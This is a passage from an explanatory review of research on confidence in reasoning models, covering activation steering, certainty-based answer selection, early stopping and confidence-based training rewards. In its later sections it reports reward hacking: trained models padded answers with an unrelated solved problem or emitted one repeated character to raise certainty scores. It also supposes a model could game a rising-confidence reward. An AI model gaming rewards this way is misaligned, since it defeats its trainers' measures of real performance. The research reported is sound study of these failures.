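If confidence determined when a model stops reasoning, a model with high confidence in its answer should stop soon after finding it. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied this in Olmo 3 32B, Qwen3-32B and the distilled Qwen model. They used a language model to mark each "answer proposal", a sentence that gives an answer and after which the reasoning could plausibly stop.

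Across five benchmarks, about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer. The models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average, and about six times in the traces with only one distinct answer. A word such as "Wait" or "But" came immediately after 52% to 62% of the proposals before the last one, depending on the model, but after less than 2% of final proposals.

To find out whether confidence affects this choice, Cheng and colleagues extracted a "confidence direction" from each model's activations. After every proposal, they inserted "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the average digit from the model's token probabilities. For example, probabilities of 20% for 7, 50% for 8 and 30% for 9 give 8.1. They split the proposals at the median and took 100 from each half. The direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations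 at the end of the inserted sentence:

v = average(h at high confidence) − average(h at low confidence)

Here h stands for the activations at one layer. Adding a multiple of v to h while the model runs pushes the model towards the high-confidence state, and subtracting it does the opposite. This technique is called steering.

### What steering changes

The first two rows of the table show how steering at a proposal changed the probability that the next word would be "Wait" or a similar word. The next two show how the number of further proposals changed when the researchers kept steering from an earlier proposal onwards. In the last two, they steered weakly from the start of the trace.

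| | Olmo 3 32B | Qwen3-32B | Distilled Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking word, confidence subtracted | +36 points | +42 points | +40 points |
| Backtracking word, confidence added | −22 points | −22 points | −34 points |
| Further proposals, confidence subtracted | +6.0 | +4.9 | +3.3 |
| Further proposals, confidence added | −6.2 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Trace length, confidence added from the start | −15.2% | −8.4% | −20.0% |
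| Accuracy, confidence added from the start | −2.3 points | −0.4 points | −1.2 points |

When the researchers steered from an earlier proposal, adding confidence shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average, and subtracting confidence lengthened it by 2,511. Accuracy barely changed, probably because most proposals were already the model's final answer. Steering from the start did more harm on hard problems, lowering Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 from 80.8% to 75.8%. Starting after the model had written 5,000 tokens avoided most of that loss but roughly halved the reduction in length.

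Added confidence can also stop a model from fixing a mistake. Cheng and colleagues looked at wrong proposals on questions that the same model had answered correctly in another attempt. Without steering, Olmo went on to reach the correct answer in 16% of continuations. Steering toward more confidence lowered this to 11%, and steering toward less confidence raised it to 18%. The other two models showed smaller changes in the same direction.

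The confidence direction reflects more than how far along the trace is. High-confidence proposals tend to come later, so the researchers built another version from groups of proposals at similar positions, and it kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. The confidence direction is also more than a signal to stop. A direction extracted from the difference between final and earlier proposals changed backtracking about as much but had far less effect on stated confidence.

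Text can have a similar effect. When the researchers added a neutral restatement of the answer after one of Qwen3-32B's proposals, the chance that the model would end its reasoning within 128 tokens rose by 18 percentage points. A confident restatement raised it by 27 points. Much of the confident restatement's effect therefore came from repeating the answer, which adds no evidence that the answer is right.

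### The weak link between confidence and stopping

Steering a model's activations can change when it stops, but this does not show that confidence normally determines when it stops. Without steering, the correlation between stated confidence and stopping was only 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 among proposals within the same trace. These values are far below the 0.59 and 0.57, approximately, that a perfect relationship would give, given that each trace has many proposals and only one stopping point. On traces that ended in a wrong answer, the correlation across all proposals was 0.01.

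Cheng and colleagues also found no significant relationship between the entropy of the model's token predictions in a proposal sentence and whether that proposal was the final one. A model can evidently word an answer with as much certainty when it is about to recheck it as when it is about to stop.

In two of the models, activations correlated more strongly with stopping than stated confidence did. Cheng and colleagues measured how far each proposal's activations lay along the confidence direction. On a test set with equal numbers of final and earlier proposals, this measure correlated with stopping at 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen3, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for stated confidence. In the distilled model, the correlation was zero, even though steering worked there too. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which the distilled model did not receive, may strengthen the link.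 They also found traces in which a model settled on an answer because it had already spent a long time on the problem, without expressing confidence in it.

Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested how expressions of confidence affect whether a model answers alone or asks a search or retrieval tool for help. Near the end of a reasoning trace, they inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" and let the model continue. Across nine open-weight models and two sets of questions, models asked for help more often after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. In two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

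A model that responded usefully to doubt would ask for help mainly on questions it could not answer alone. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a change of decision as appropriate if the model switched to asking for help on a question it had got wrong without the tool, or to answering alone on one it had got right. The median share of appropriate changes was 42%, only 2 percentage points higher than if the same number of changes had been made on randomly chosen questions.

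## Token certainty as a guide to which answer is right

Because token certainty takes little compute to measure, several methods use it to choose among a model's answers or to decide when to stop reasoning. But token certainty mostly reflects how hard a question is for the model. When a model answers the same question many times, token certainty is only slightly better than chance at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

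### Four measures

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, compared four measures of token certainty. Each uses the 20 most likely next tokens, with probabilities p₀ ≥ p₁ ≥ … ≥ p₁₉:

- **Self-certainty:** −(1/20) Σ log p_j
- **Negative entropy:** Σ p_j log p_j
- **Maximum log-probability:** log p₀
- **Logit gap:** log p₀ − log p₁₉

All four tend to rise as the prediction becomes more concentrated. Self-certainty rises because giving one token nearly all the probability leaves very little for the others, and the logarithms of tiny probabilities are large negative numbers. This table applies the formulas to three invented predictions, using natural logarithms and four tokens instead of 20.

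| Probabilities | Self-certainty | Negative entropy | Maximum log-probability | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.51 | −1.28 | −0.92 | 1.39 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.46 | −0.17 | −0.03 | 4.57 |
| 0.97, 0.0298, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 5.49 | −0.14 | −0.03 | 9.18 |

The last two predictions give the top token the same probability, but one has twice the logit gap of the other. Self-certainty and the logit gap depend heavily on tokens the model will almost never choose.

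To score a whole trace, the researchers average the token scores s_t over a set of positions I:

S = (1/|I|) Σ_{t∈I} s_t

The set can include every token or only part of the trace, such as the last 500 tokens.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

A certainty score could predict which questions a model is likely to get right, or which of its responses to one question are right. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right nine times, and all ten responses have a certainty of 1. It gets the second right once, and all ten responses have a certainty of 0. Pooling the 20 responses gives an AUROC of 0.9, because most right answers come from the first question and most wrong ones from the second. Within each question the AUROC is 0.5, because all ten scores are the same.

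The researchers collected 512 responses to each question in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond from five reasoning models. For the within-question test, they calculated the AUROC separately for each question that had both right and wrong answers, then averaged the results. For the across-question test, they compared pairs of questions and calculated how often the question the model answered more accurately also had the higher average certainty. Chance is 0.5 on both tests. The table gives the results for the logit gap.

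| | Within questions | Across questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.568 | 0.732 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.529 | 0.668 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.740 |

For every model and every measure, certainty was a better guide to which answers were right across questions than within them. Self-certainty had almost the same averages as the logit gap, while negative entropy and maximum log-probability averaged only about 0.53 within questions.

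Part of this advantage comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which only the across-question test includes. When Zhou and colleagues restricted both tests to questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, the across-question score for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666. Its lead over the within-question score was then not statistically significant, and for Gemma 4 26B the within-question score was higher.

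Another comparison used single responses instead of question averages. A right answer had a larger logit gap than a wrong answer 80% of the time when the two answered different questions, but only 58% of the time when they answered the same question. About 99% of possible pairs of right and wrong answers combined answers to different questions, so the pooled AUROC of 0.799 hid the weak result within questions.

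Most studies of stated confidence and answer entropy collect one answer per question. A high AUROC in such a study means that the signal can identify questions the model is likely to get wrong, which is useful for deciding when to ask for help. It does not mean that the signal can pick the best of several answers to one question. Training methods that reward a model's more certain responses to a question also depend on how well certainty separates right from wrong answers to the same question.

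### Words, digits and filler

Token certainty also depends on the kind of text the model is writing. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the average logit gap was 14.6 for word-like tokens, 18.5 for punctuation and formatting, 19.6 for mathematical symbols and 23.1 for digits. When a word took two tokens, the average rose from 15.1 on the first to 21.4 on the second, probably because the first piece leaves few ways to finish the word. A trace full of arithmetic can therefore score higher than one that explains the same solution in prose.

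Correcting for this helped only a little. Giving the four kinds of token equal weight raised Qwen3-8B's within-question AUROC from 0.674 to 0.684 and slightly lowered Gemma 4 E4B's. Ignoring the later pieces of words and numbers improved within-question results in fewer than nine of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, whichever measure the researchers used.

*U-Space* (2026) tested how irrelevant text affects uncertainty scores. It held a question and answer fixed and filled the reasoning section with increasingly long counting sequences (1, 2, 3 and so on). Scores that add up a value for every token rose with the amount of filler. Averaging over tokens avoids that particular problem.

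Certainty can rise during a reasoning trace whether or not the answer is right. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that token uncertainty fell by similar amounts in correct and incorrect traces from Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K. The uncertainty curves of the two groups overlapped, but their averages separated in some parts of the trace, and the shape of the whole curve strongly predicted correctness.

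### The beginning and end of a trace

Over the first 1,000 tokens of a trace, Zhou and colleagues' logit gap indicates a question's difficulty almost as well as it does over the full trace, but it doesn't indicate which response is right. It scored 0.723 across questions, compared with 0.740 for the full trace, but 0.500 within questions, no better than chance. The within-question score was 0.626 over the last 1,000 tokens, slightly better than for the full trace, and 0.651 over the last 5% of the trace.

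This late signal reflects more than certainty about the answer's own tokens, since removing them from the last 1,000 tokens barely changed the within-question score (0.628). The answer tokens alone scored 0.633 within questions but did worse than the reasoning across questions. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that on arithmetic word problems, averaging probabilities over the whole response gave better calibrated confidence than using only the answer tokens, for every model and dataset. Small differences in certainty along the trace added up to a useful signal.

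Zhou and colleagues then used early certainty to decide how many responses to generate and late certainty to weight their votes. They generated responses until 32 had an average logit gap above a set threshold over the first 1,000 tokens, or until they had generated 256. Hard questions therefore tended to get more responses. They ranked the responses from lowest to highest average logit gap over the last 500 tokens and weighted each vote by its rank, so the most certain of 40 responses counted 40 times as much as the least certain.

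| | Accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 256 responses | 78.71% | 100% |
| Majority vote, 32 responses | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| Early certainty sets the number, majority vote | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Early certainty sets the number, late certainty weights the votes | 79.54% | 17.6% |

The full method beat the 256-response vote with 17.6% as many tokens, but a plain vote among 32 responses provides most of that saving. Using early certainty to choose the number of responses raised accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points over the 32-response vote and used about 40% more tokens. The weighting added 1.10 points on average, with gains of 1 to 3 points for the two Qwen models and Gemma 4 E4B and none for Gemma 4 26B. Applying the same weights to a fixed set of 32 responses would show whether the early measurement is worth the extra tokens.

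Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Sample*, made a similar decision from one finished trace. They trained a small network to predict whether its answer was correct, using answer confidence after each sentence, token entropy, length and features of the wording. They generated more traces and took a vote only if the answer looked doubtful. Compared with always using the full set of traces, this cut token use by 71.7% and changed accuracy by −0.41 ± 0.58 percentage points. Token certainty is better suited to deciding which questions need more work.

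### Choosing traces with DeepConf

DeepConf, a method from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, relies on certainty to choose among responses to the same question. It calculates self-certainty for each token and averages it over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens. A trace's score can be the average of its last window, the average of its lowest 10% of windows, or its single lowest window. DeepConf keeps the highest-scoring 10% or 90% of the traces and weights their votes by score:

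V(a) = Σ_t C_t · 1[answer(t) = a]

Here C_t is the score of trace t, and the last term is 1 if the trace gives answer a and 0 otherwise.

DeepConf can also stop weak traces early. It first generates 16 complete traces to set a threshold, then abandons any later trace as soon as confidence in its current window falls below that threshold. Sampling ends when one answer has at least 95% of the vote weight or the budget runs out.

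On AIME 2025, voting among only the 10% of 512 gpt-oss-120b traces with the highest token confidence in their last window raised accuracy from 97.0% to 99.9%, which is about one more of the 30 problems solved. The same filter helped an 8-billion-parameter distilled model much more on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, raising its accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9%. But it lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on HMMT 2025 from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu, Wang and colleagues attribute such losses to high confidence in wrong answers, which they call a key limitation.

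In DeepConf's main results, weighting votes by average certainty without filtering out any reasoning traces changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so most of the method's gains come from filtering. The best share of traces to keep is hard to know in advance, because it varies by benchmark and finding it requires an answer key. *Believe Your Model* (2026) tested thresholds in steps of one percentage point on Qwen3-8B and found that the best share ranged from 6% to 96% across five benchmarks.

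Zhou and colleagues ran DeepConf on their own five models. With 256 complete traces, keeping the top 10% by last-window score raised average accuracy from 78.71% to 79.29%, but keeping the top 10% by the score of their lowest windows reduced it to 77.51%. The version that stops traces early and keeps 10% reached 76.89% while using the same share of tokens (17.6%) as their method. Choosing the single trace with the highest self-certainty reached only 73.85%, so the most certain response is evidently less reliable than the most common one.

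Voting results test certainty only indirectly, though. In another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, four of five responses give the same wrong answer with a certainty of 1 each, and the fifth gives the right answer with a certainty of 2. The score ranks the right response above the wrong ones, but the wrong answer still wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2.

Changes in certainty may be more useful than its level. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) weighted votes by how certainty changed along each trace and reports an average improvement of 5.4% over majority voting. The method also beat DeepConf's whole-trace average by 4.8% and its last-window version by 1.7%. These results are the best evidence here that the trajectory of certainty contains information that is lost in an average. They also suggest that certainty can identify the right answer better than the weak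 within-question scores for averaged certainty indicate.

### Trace length

Wrong answers often follow longer traces, so a certainty score that falls with length could predict correctness without adding any information beyond the token count. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this in October on 8,000 traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 16 traces for each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. The study compared right and wrong answers only within the same problem and excluded traces that ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

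To remove the effect of length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from each certainty score and from the logarithm of the trace's length, then fitted a line predicting the first from the second. Mallappa then tested whether the part of the score that the line did not explain could separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Within-question AUROC | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
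| Length alone, shorter ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

After controlling for trace length, the lowest-window score was no better than chance. Part of the reason is that DeepConf takes the minimum across windows, and a longer trace has more windows, so its minimum tends to be lower even if the model is equally certain on average. Averaging over 2,048 tokens smooths out random variation, but not slow drifts in certainty that last longer than the window. When Mallappa extended the measured part of long MATH-500 traces from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest-window score fell by 0.74. Shuffling the token scores within each trace, which removes the slow drift, reduced the fall to 0.15.

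Fu, Wang and colleagues argue that drops in certainty around words such as "wait" disrupt reasoning and lead to errors. Mallappa found that these drops lasted about 50 tokens and had the same shape in right and wrong traces. The drops were only slightly more frequent in wrong traces, where such words appeared 6.7 times per thousand tokens on MATH-500, compared with 5.8 in right ones.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found a similar problem with counting words of doubt. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after removing the effect of length. Length was a weaker guide on multiple-choice questions, with AUROCs as low as 0.521.

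Removing the effect of length is a strict test. If doubt makes a model both less certain and more inclined to write further checks, certainty and length are two signs of the same state, and removing one will weaken the other. DeepConf's score therefore added nothing to length in this model, but it may still have been related to correctness. Mallappa also simulated early stopping. With half the full number of tokens, generating fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 88.4% for the best stopping rule based on certainty. On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

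The study was limited to one small model, and only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong answers. On GSM8K, 75% of the answered traces were shorter than DeepConf's window, so their lowest-window score was the same as their average. DeepConf's largest gains came from bigger models on harder problems with longer traces, where the relationship between length and correctness may differ. A score over a fixed number of final tokens, like Zhou and colleagues', avoids the bias that comes from taking a minimum over more windows in longer traces.

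### Confident steps in wrong traces

Low certainty can even be a good sign. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *THINKROUTER*, studied soft thinking, a technique in which the model does not commit to one token at each reasoning step. A program instead feeds it a blend of the most likely tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them), weighted by probability:

ẽ = Σ_v p(v) E(v)

The model switches back to ordinary tokens for its answer. Researchers tested Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on GPQA-Diamond and a set of programming problems, counting the steps at which the top token's probability was below a threshold. In most cases, traces with wrong answers had a smaller share of these low-confidence steps than traces with right answers, especially for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9.

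Xu and colleagues suggest that blending incompatible alternatives adds noise, which can build up until the model becomes confident in a poorly supported direction. Their remedy uses an ordinary token when the top probability is low and a blend otherwise. It was more accurate than soft thinking on average for all four models tested, which fits the explanation but does not confirm it.

The finding may not apply to ordinary reasoning, where choosing one token removes the ambiguity at each step. But Zhou and colleagues' results give no reason to expect the opposite pattern in every model. They tested maximum log-probability, which uses the same top-token probability, and its within-question AUROC was 0.493 for Qwen3-8B and 0.471 for Gemma 4 26B. Both values are just below the chance level of 0.5, so wrong responses were, if anything, slightly more certain.

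Xu and colleagues also found that certainty was often low or falling sharply just before the model ended its reasoning. The choice between writing another sentence and stopping can be uncertain even when the answer is settled. A rule that ends the reasoning only when token certainty is high could therefore miss the point where the model is ready to stop.

### Stopping with DEER

DEER, from Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, avoids that problem by measuring certainty only on a trial answer. Whenever the model writes a word such as "Wait", DEER replaces it with a prompt for the final answer. It then averages the highest token probability at each of the answer's n positions:

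C = (1/n) Σ_i max p(a_i)

If C is above a threshold, the model stops reasoning and writes its conclusion. Otherwise, DEER discards the trial answer and lets the model continue reasoning. This is forced answering with a particular way of combining probabilities, which can overstate confidence in long answers. For example, if a formula has nine tokens at 100% and one at 60%, C is 0.96, although the probability of the whole formula is 0.60.

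In the first tests, on four distilled models, DEER shortened responses by 31% to 43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. Results on individual benchmarks varied more. For the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 50% to 60% on AIME 2024 (three more problems solved) but fell from 82.5% to 77.5% on another competition (two fewer). Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) later extended the tests to 11 models and ten benchmarks, where DEER shortened traces by 19.1% to 80.1% and raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%.

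Certainty is fairly good at identifying easy questions, which a model can often answer long before its trace ends, as tests of early exit with probes also found. Stopping early can therefore produce these savings even if certainty is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones to the same question. When Yang, Si and colleagues stopped one distilled model after 20% of the reasoning steps, it still correctly answered 60.8% of the MATH-500 problems it had originally got right, compared with 35.1% on GPQA-Diamond. The risk is that the model stops at a confident wrong answer it would have corrected later, because Zhou and colleagues found answer-token certainty to be weak at comparing answers to the same question.

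Qwen3 models are prone to this kind of overconfidence. According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), DEER therefore stops them only if confidence in the trial answer is high and the model then produces the marker that ends its reasoning. When the study tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500, stopping on the marker alone was more accurate than stopping on confidence alone. The study attributes this to training, in which the model learns when to produce the marker.

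## Training models to gain confidence gradually

Researchers can also reward models during training for how their confidence changes. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, rewarded models for becoming more confident as they reasoned. They had found that traces with premature confidence, in which the model is already sure of its answer near the start, tended to contain more flawed reasoning. Other methods reward certainty itself, which can reinforce mistakes unless the reward also depends on the answer being right.

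### Premature confidence and flawed reasoning

Gai and colleagues cut each trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they forced the model to answer several times and measured its confidence as the share of those answers that matched its final answer. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between confidence and position in the trace. The correlation is 1 if confidence rises at every point and near 0 if it has no consistent direction. They called a trace prematurely confident if the correlation was below 0.4.

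The correlation does not measure how much confidence rises. A trajectory that rises slowly from 95% to 100% counts as gradual, while one that stays around 30% until the end can count as premature, even though the model's confidence was never high. A second score that accounts for the size of the rise classified over 87% of traces the same way.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. To find flaws in the reasoning, they had OpenAI's o3-mini break each trace into single statements and check each against the question and earlier statements. MuSR, one of the four benchmarks, has long puzzles such as murder mysteries.

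| | Flaws per trace, premature | Flaws per trace, gradual | Traces with a flaw, premature | Traces with a flaw, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% | 16.2% |
| GPQA | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| LSAT | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% | about 94% |
| MuSR | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% | 63.3% |

Prematurely confident traces had 2.8 times as many flaws on CSQA but only about 1.1 times as many on GPQA and MuSR. At some other thresholds, they had fewer flaws on MuSR. The figures combine the two models, so some of the difference could come from one model producing both more flat trajectories and more flaws.

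The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. One CSQA question asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The model wrote that murder would probably cause a person to go to jail, not prevent it, but then answered "go to jail". In another example, the model was asked which idea a man would dislike. It wrote that he would probably favour one option and chose a different one. Gai and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but the quoted reasoning fits the answer.

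Wrong answers usually come with flawed reasoning, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only correct answers. On CSQA, 10.0% of the prematurely confident traces had a flaw, compared with 4.8% of the others. With the threshold at 0.5, the figures were 12.5% and 3.7%. On GPQA, the figures were 71.4% and 56.8% at the original threshold, and 64.5% and 61.0% at 0.5. Wrong answers therefore explain much, but not all, of the gap on CSQA.

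Premature confidence is also often harmless. Among correct CSQA answers, o3-mini found no flaw in 90% of the prematurely confident traces. On an easy question, the model may not need to reason to get the right answer.

### Rewarding a rise in confidence

The training method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models. The model answers each question several times, and each response gets a reward r, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

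A = (r − average r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If two of eight responses are right, the right ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

Gai and colleagues adjust these advantages in a method they call progressive confidence shaping:

1. They cut each response at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its reasoning and force an answer at each point.
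2. They record c, the share of ten forced answers that are correct. For mathematics and science questions, they use the correct answer's probability instead.
3. They multiply the six values by the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, and add up the results.
4. They multiply this score by a constant η, which sets the strength of the adjustment, and subtract it from the advantage.

The new advantage is therefore A − η Σ w_k c_k. This table applies the formula to four invented trajectories with η = 0.5.

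| Trajectory | Values of c | Score | Change in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat and high | 0.9 throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Flat and low | 0.1 throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Steady rise | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | −0.70 | +0.35 |
| Jump halfway | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.90 | +0.45 |

For the steady rise, the sum is 0 + 0.06 + 0.04 − 0.06 − 0.24 − 0.50 = −0.70. A flat trajectory scores zero at any confidence level because the weights add up to zero. A response that is confident early therefore loses the bonus but isn't penalized unless its confidence later falls. A sudden jump halfway through earns the largest bonus, so the method rewards a rise in confidence whether or not it is gradual.

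### Results on arithmetic, mathematics and misleading hints

In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, such as 936 from 467, 55 and 524. The harder version in the table has larger numbers and targets. The baseline is GRPO without the confidence adjustment, and each comparison uses the same base model for both methods.

| | GRPO | With confidence shaping |
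|---|---|---|
| Easier Countdown, accuracy | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Harder Countdown, accuracy | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Harder Countdown, traces with a flaw | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Harder Countdown, correct traces with a flaw | 23.5% | 9.2% |
| AIME 2025, solved at least once in 64 attempts | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| AIME with a misleading hint, hint mentioned | 15.2% | 22.2% |
| GSM-Hard with a misleading hint, hint mentioned | 5.4% | 8.2% |

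The gain on harder Countdown problems is very large, although the baseline is about 30% in the paper's appendix instead of 19.1%. On AIME, the improvement is two more problems solved out of 30. The same model also solved two more of 30 HMMT problems, but the researchers had used HMMT to choose which training checkpoint to test.

Some of the Countdown gain, but not all of it, comes from partial credit. If all eight responses are wrong, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from them. With confidence shaping, a wrong response can still get a bonus if forced answers become correct partway through. When Gai and colleagues adjusted the advantages of correct responses only, which removed the partial credit, accuracy still rose by 24 percentage points, compared with 42 for the full method.

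In the hint experiments, the researchers added a misleading hint to each question and searched the traces for phrases that acknowledged it, such as references to a professor. The adjusted model mentioned the hint more often but still left it out of 78% of AIME traces and 92% of GSM-Hard traces. The test didn't require the hint to affect the answer, so it would count a model that sensibly ignored the hint as having concealed it.

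### Using the correct answer during training

Gai and colleagues measured agreement with the model's own final answer when they analyzed the 32-billion-parameter models, but they used the correct answer in training. They explain that GRPO already includes a program that checks answers, whereas comparing two equations or formulas needs special matching rules. Using the correct answer also makes partial credit possible.

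The method needs no labels for individual reasoning steps, but like ordinary GRPO it needs an answer key or an automatic checker, so it could not train a model on questions whose answers nobody knows. The claim in the paper's abstract that the method needs "no external labels" is true only of step labels.

The change also means that the score can't detect premature confidence in a mistake. A model that is certain of a wrong answer from start to finish has a value of 0 at every point, the same as a model that has no idea what the answer is.

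This problem affects one of the paper's experiments on how premature confidence develops. During ordinary training on Countdown, some versions of Qwen2.5-3B stopped writing out their reasoning. When told to explain its thinking, one of these versions got 59% of 100 problems right and made 169 reasoning errors, while a version that reasoned normally got 98% right and made two errors. The first version also had more trajectories with a correlation below 0.4 (55% against 24%). But the researchers measured the trajectories against the correct answer, so many could be flat because the model never found that answer.

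In *PACR*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) also reward a rising probability of the correct answer. They add the change in its log-probability after each step to the usual reward for a correct result. Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 2.5 to 3.0 percentage points higher than with the usual reward alone. They also had GPT-5 sort correct traces by the quality of their reasoning. The probability of the correct answer rose at a larger share of steps in traces with coherent reasoning than in those with flawed reasoning.

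A model could exploit a reward for rising confidence on questions it can answer immediately, by writing text that makes forced answers fail in the first half of the trace and succeed in the second. Unfinished calculations can have this effect, as Dalton found with addition. The fall in reasoning flaws on Countdown suggests that the models were not mainly doing this, but comparing trajectories on questions they could already answer would be a more direct test.

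### Hard problems and larger models

After ordinary GRPO, models showed more premature confidence on harder Countdown problems, where reasoning should matter most. Gai and colleagues attribute this to two competing factors. "Reasoning utility" is how much more accurate a model is when training favours gradual confidence than when it favours premature confidence. "Reasoning accessibility" is how readily the model writes gradually confident traces early in training. The model rarely writes such traces on hard problems, so reinforcement learning has few good examples to strengthen.

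They compared four versions of Countdown. Two had similar utility but different accessibility, and the other two had similar accessibility but different utility. In each pair, the version with the higher value of the property that differed ended with less premature confidence. This fits the explanation, though there were only two comparisons.

Failure on hard problems also makes premature confidence look more common, because a trajectory that stays at zero gets the same score as one that stays at 90%. After ordinary training, the average score was −0.276 on the easier problems and −0.018 on the harder ones. If wrong responses score about zero, dividing by accuracy gives roughly −0.35 and −0.09 per correct response, so difficulty still seems to matter.

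Premature confidence also increased with size in the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on chemistry questions, even among correct answers. Gai and colleagues conclude that larger models are inherently more prone to it. A simpler possibility is that larger models can answer more of the questions correctly without reasoning. The researchers also say that larger models benefited more from their method, but on a wider set of science questions the smallest model gained 4.1 percentage points, the middle one 2.9 and the largest 5.8. The largest model also had more room to improve than the middle one, because its accuracy after ordinary training was lower (71.7% against 73.9%).

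### Rewarding certainty itself

Some methods need no answer key because they reward the model for being certain. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO but replaced the reward for a correct answer with self-certainty averaged over the response. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy after training on MATH problems. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

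| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked almost as well as using an answer key on mathematics and better on programming. Rewarding agreement with the model's most common answer also required no answer key and worked slightly better than self-certainty on mathematics.

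Some gains from certainty rewards come from learning to answer in the required format. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but it had initially responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which rewards low token entropy, similarly reports its largest gains in models that had struggled to follow instructions, though models that already followed them well also improved.

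Rewarding self-certainty can reinforce confident mistakes. Suppose five of eight responses give a wrong answer with a self-certainty of 20, and three give the right answer with a self-certainty of 18. GRPO then assigns an advantage of +0.77 to each wrong response and −1.29 to each right one. A reward for correctness would reverse both signs. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) warns that this risk is greatest when a model's reasoning ability is limited. GRPO also compares responses to the same question, and Zhou and colleagues found that certainty is a weak guide to correctness in such comparisons.

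Models can also become more certain without reasoning better. When Zhao and colleagues scored responses with a fixed copy of the original model, the model being trained learned to add an unrelated, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its self-certainty, but its accuracy collapsed after about 100 updates. Scoring with the current version of the model prevented this. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded low token entropy instead, Qwen2.5-1.5B soon produced the same character for every prompt.

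*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared five rewards that use no answer key, all on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and found that such rewards eventually fail however carefully researchers tune the training. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

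### Rewarding falling entropy

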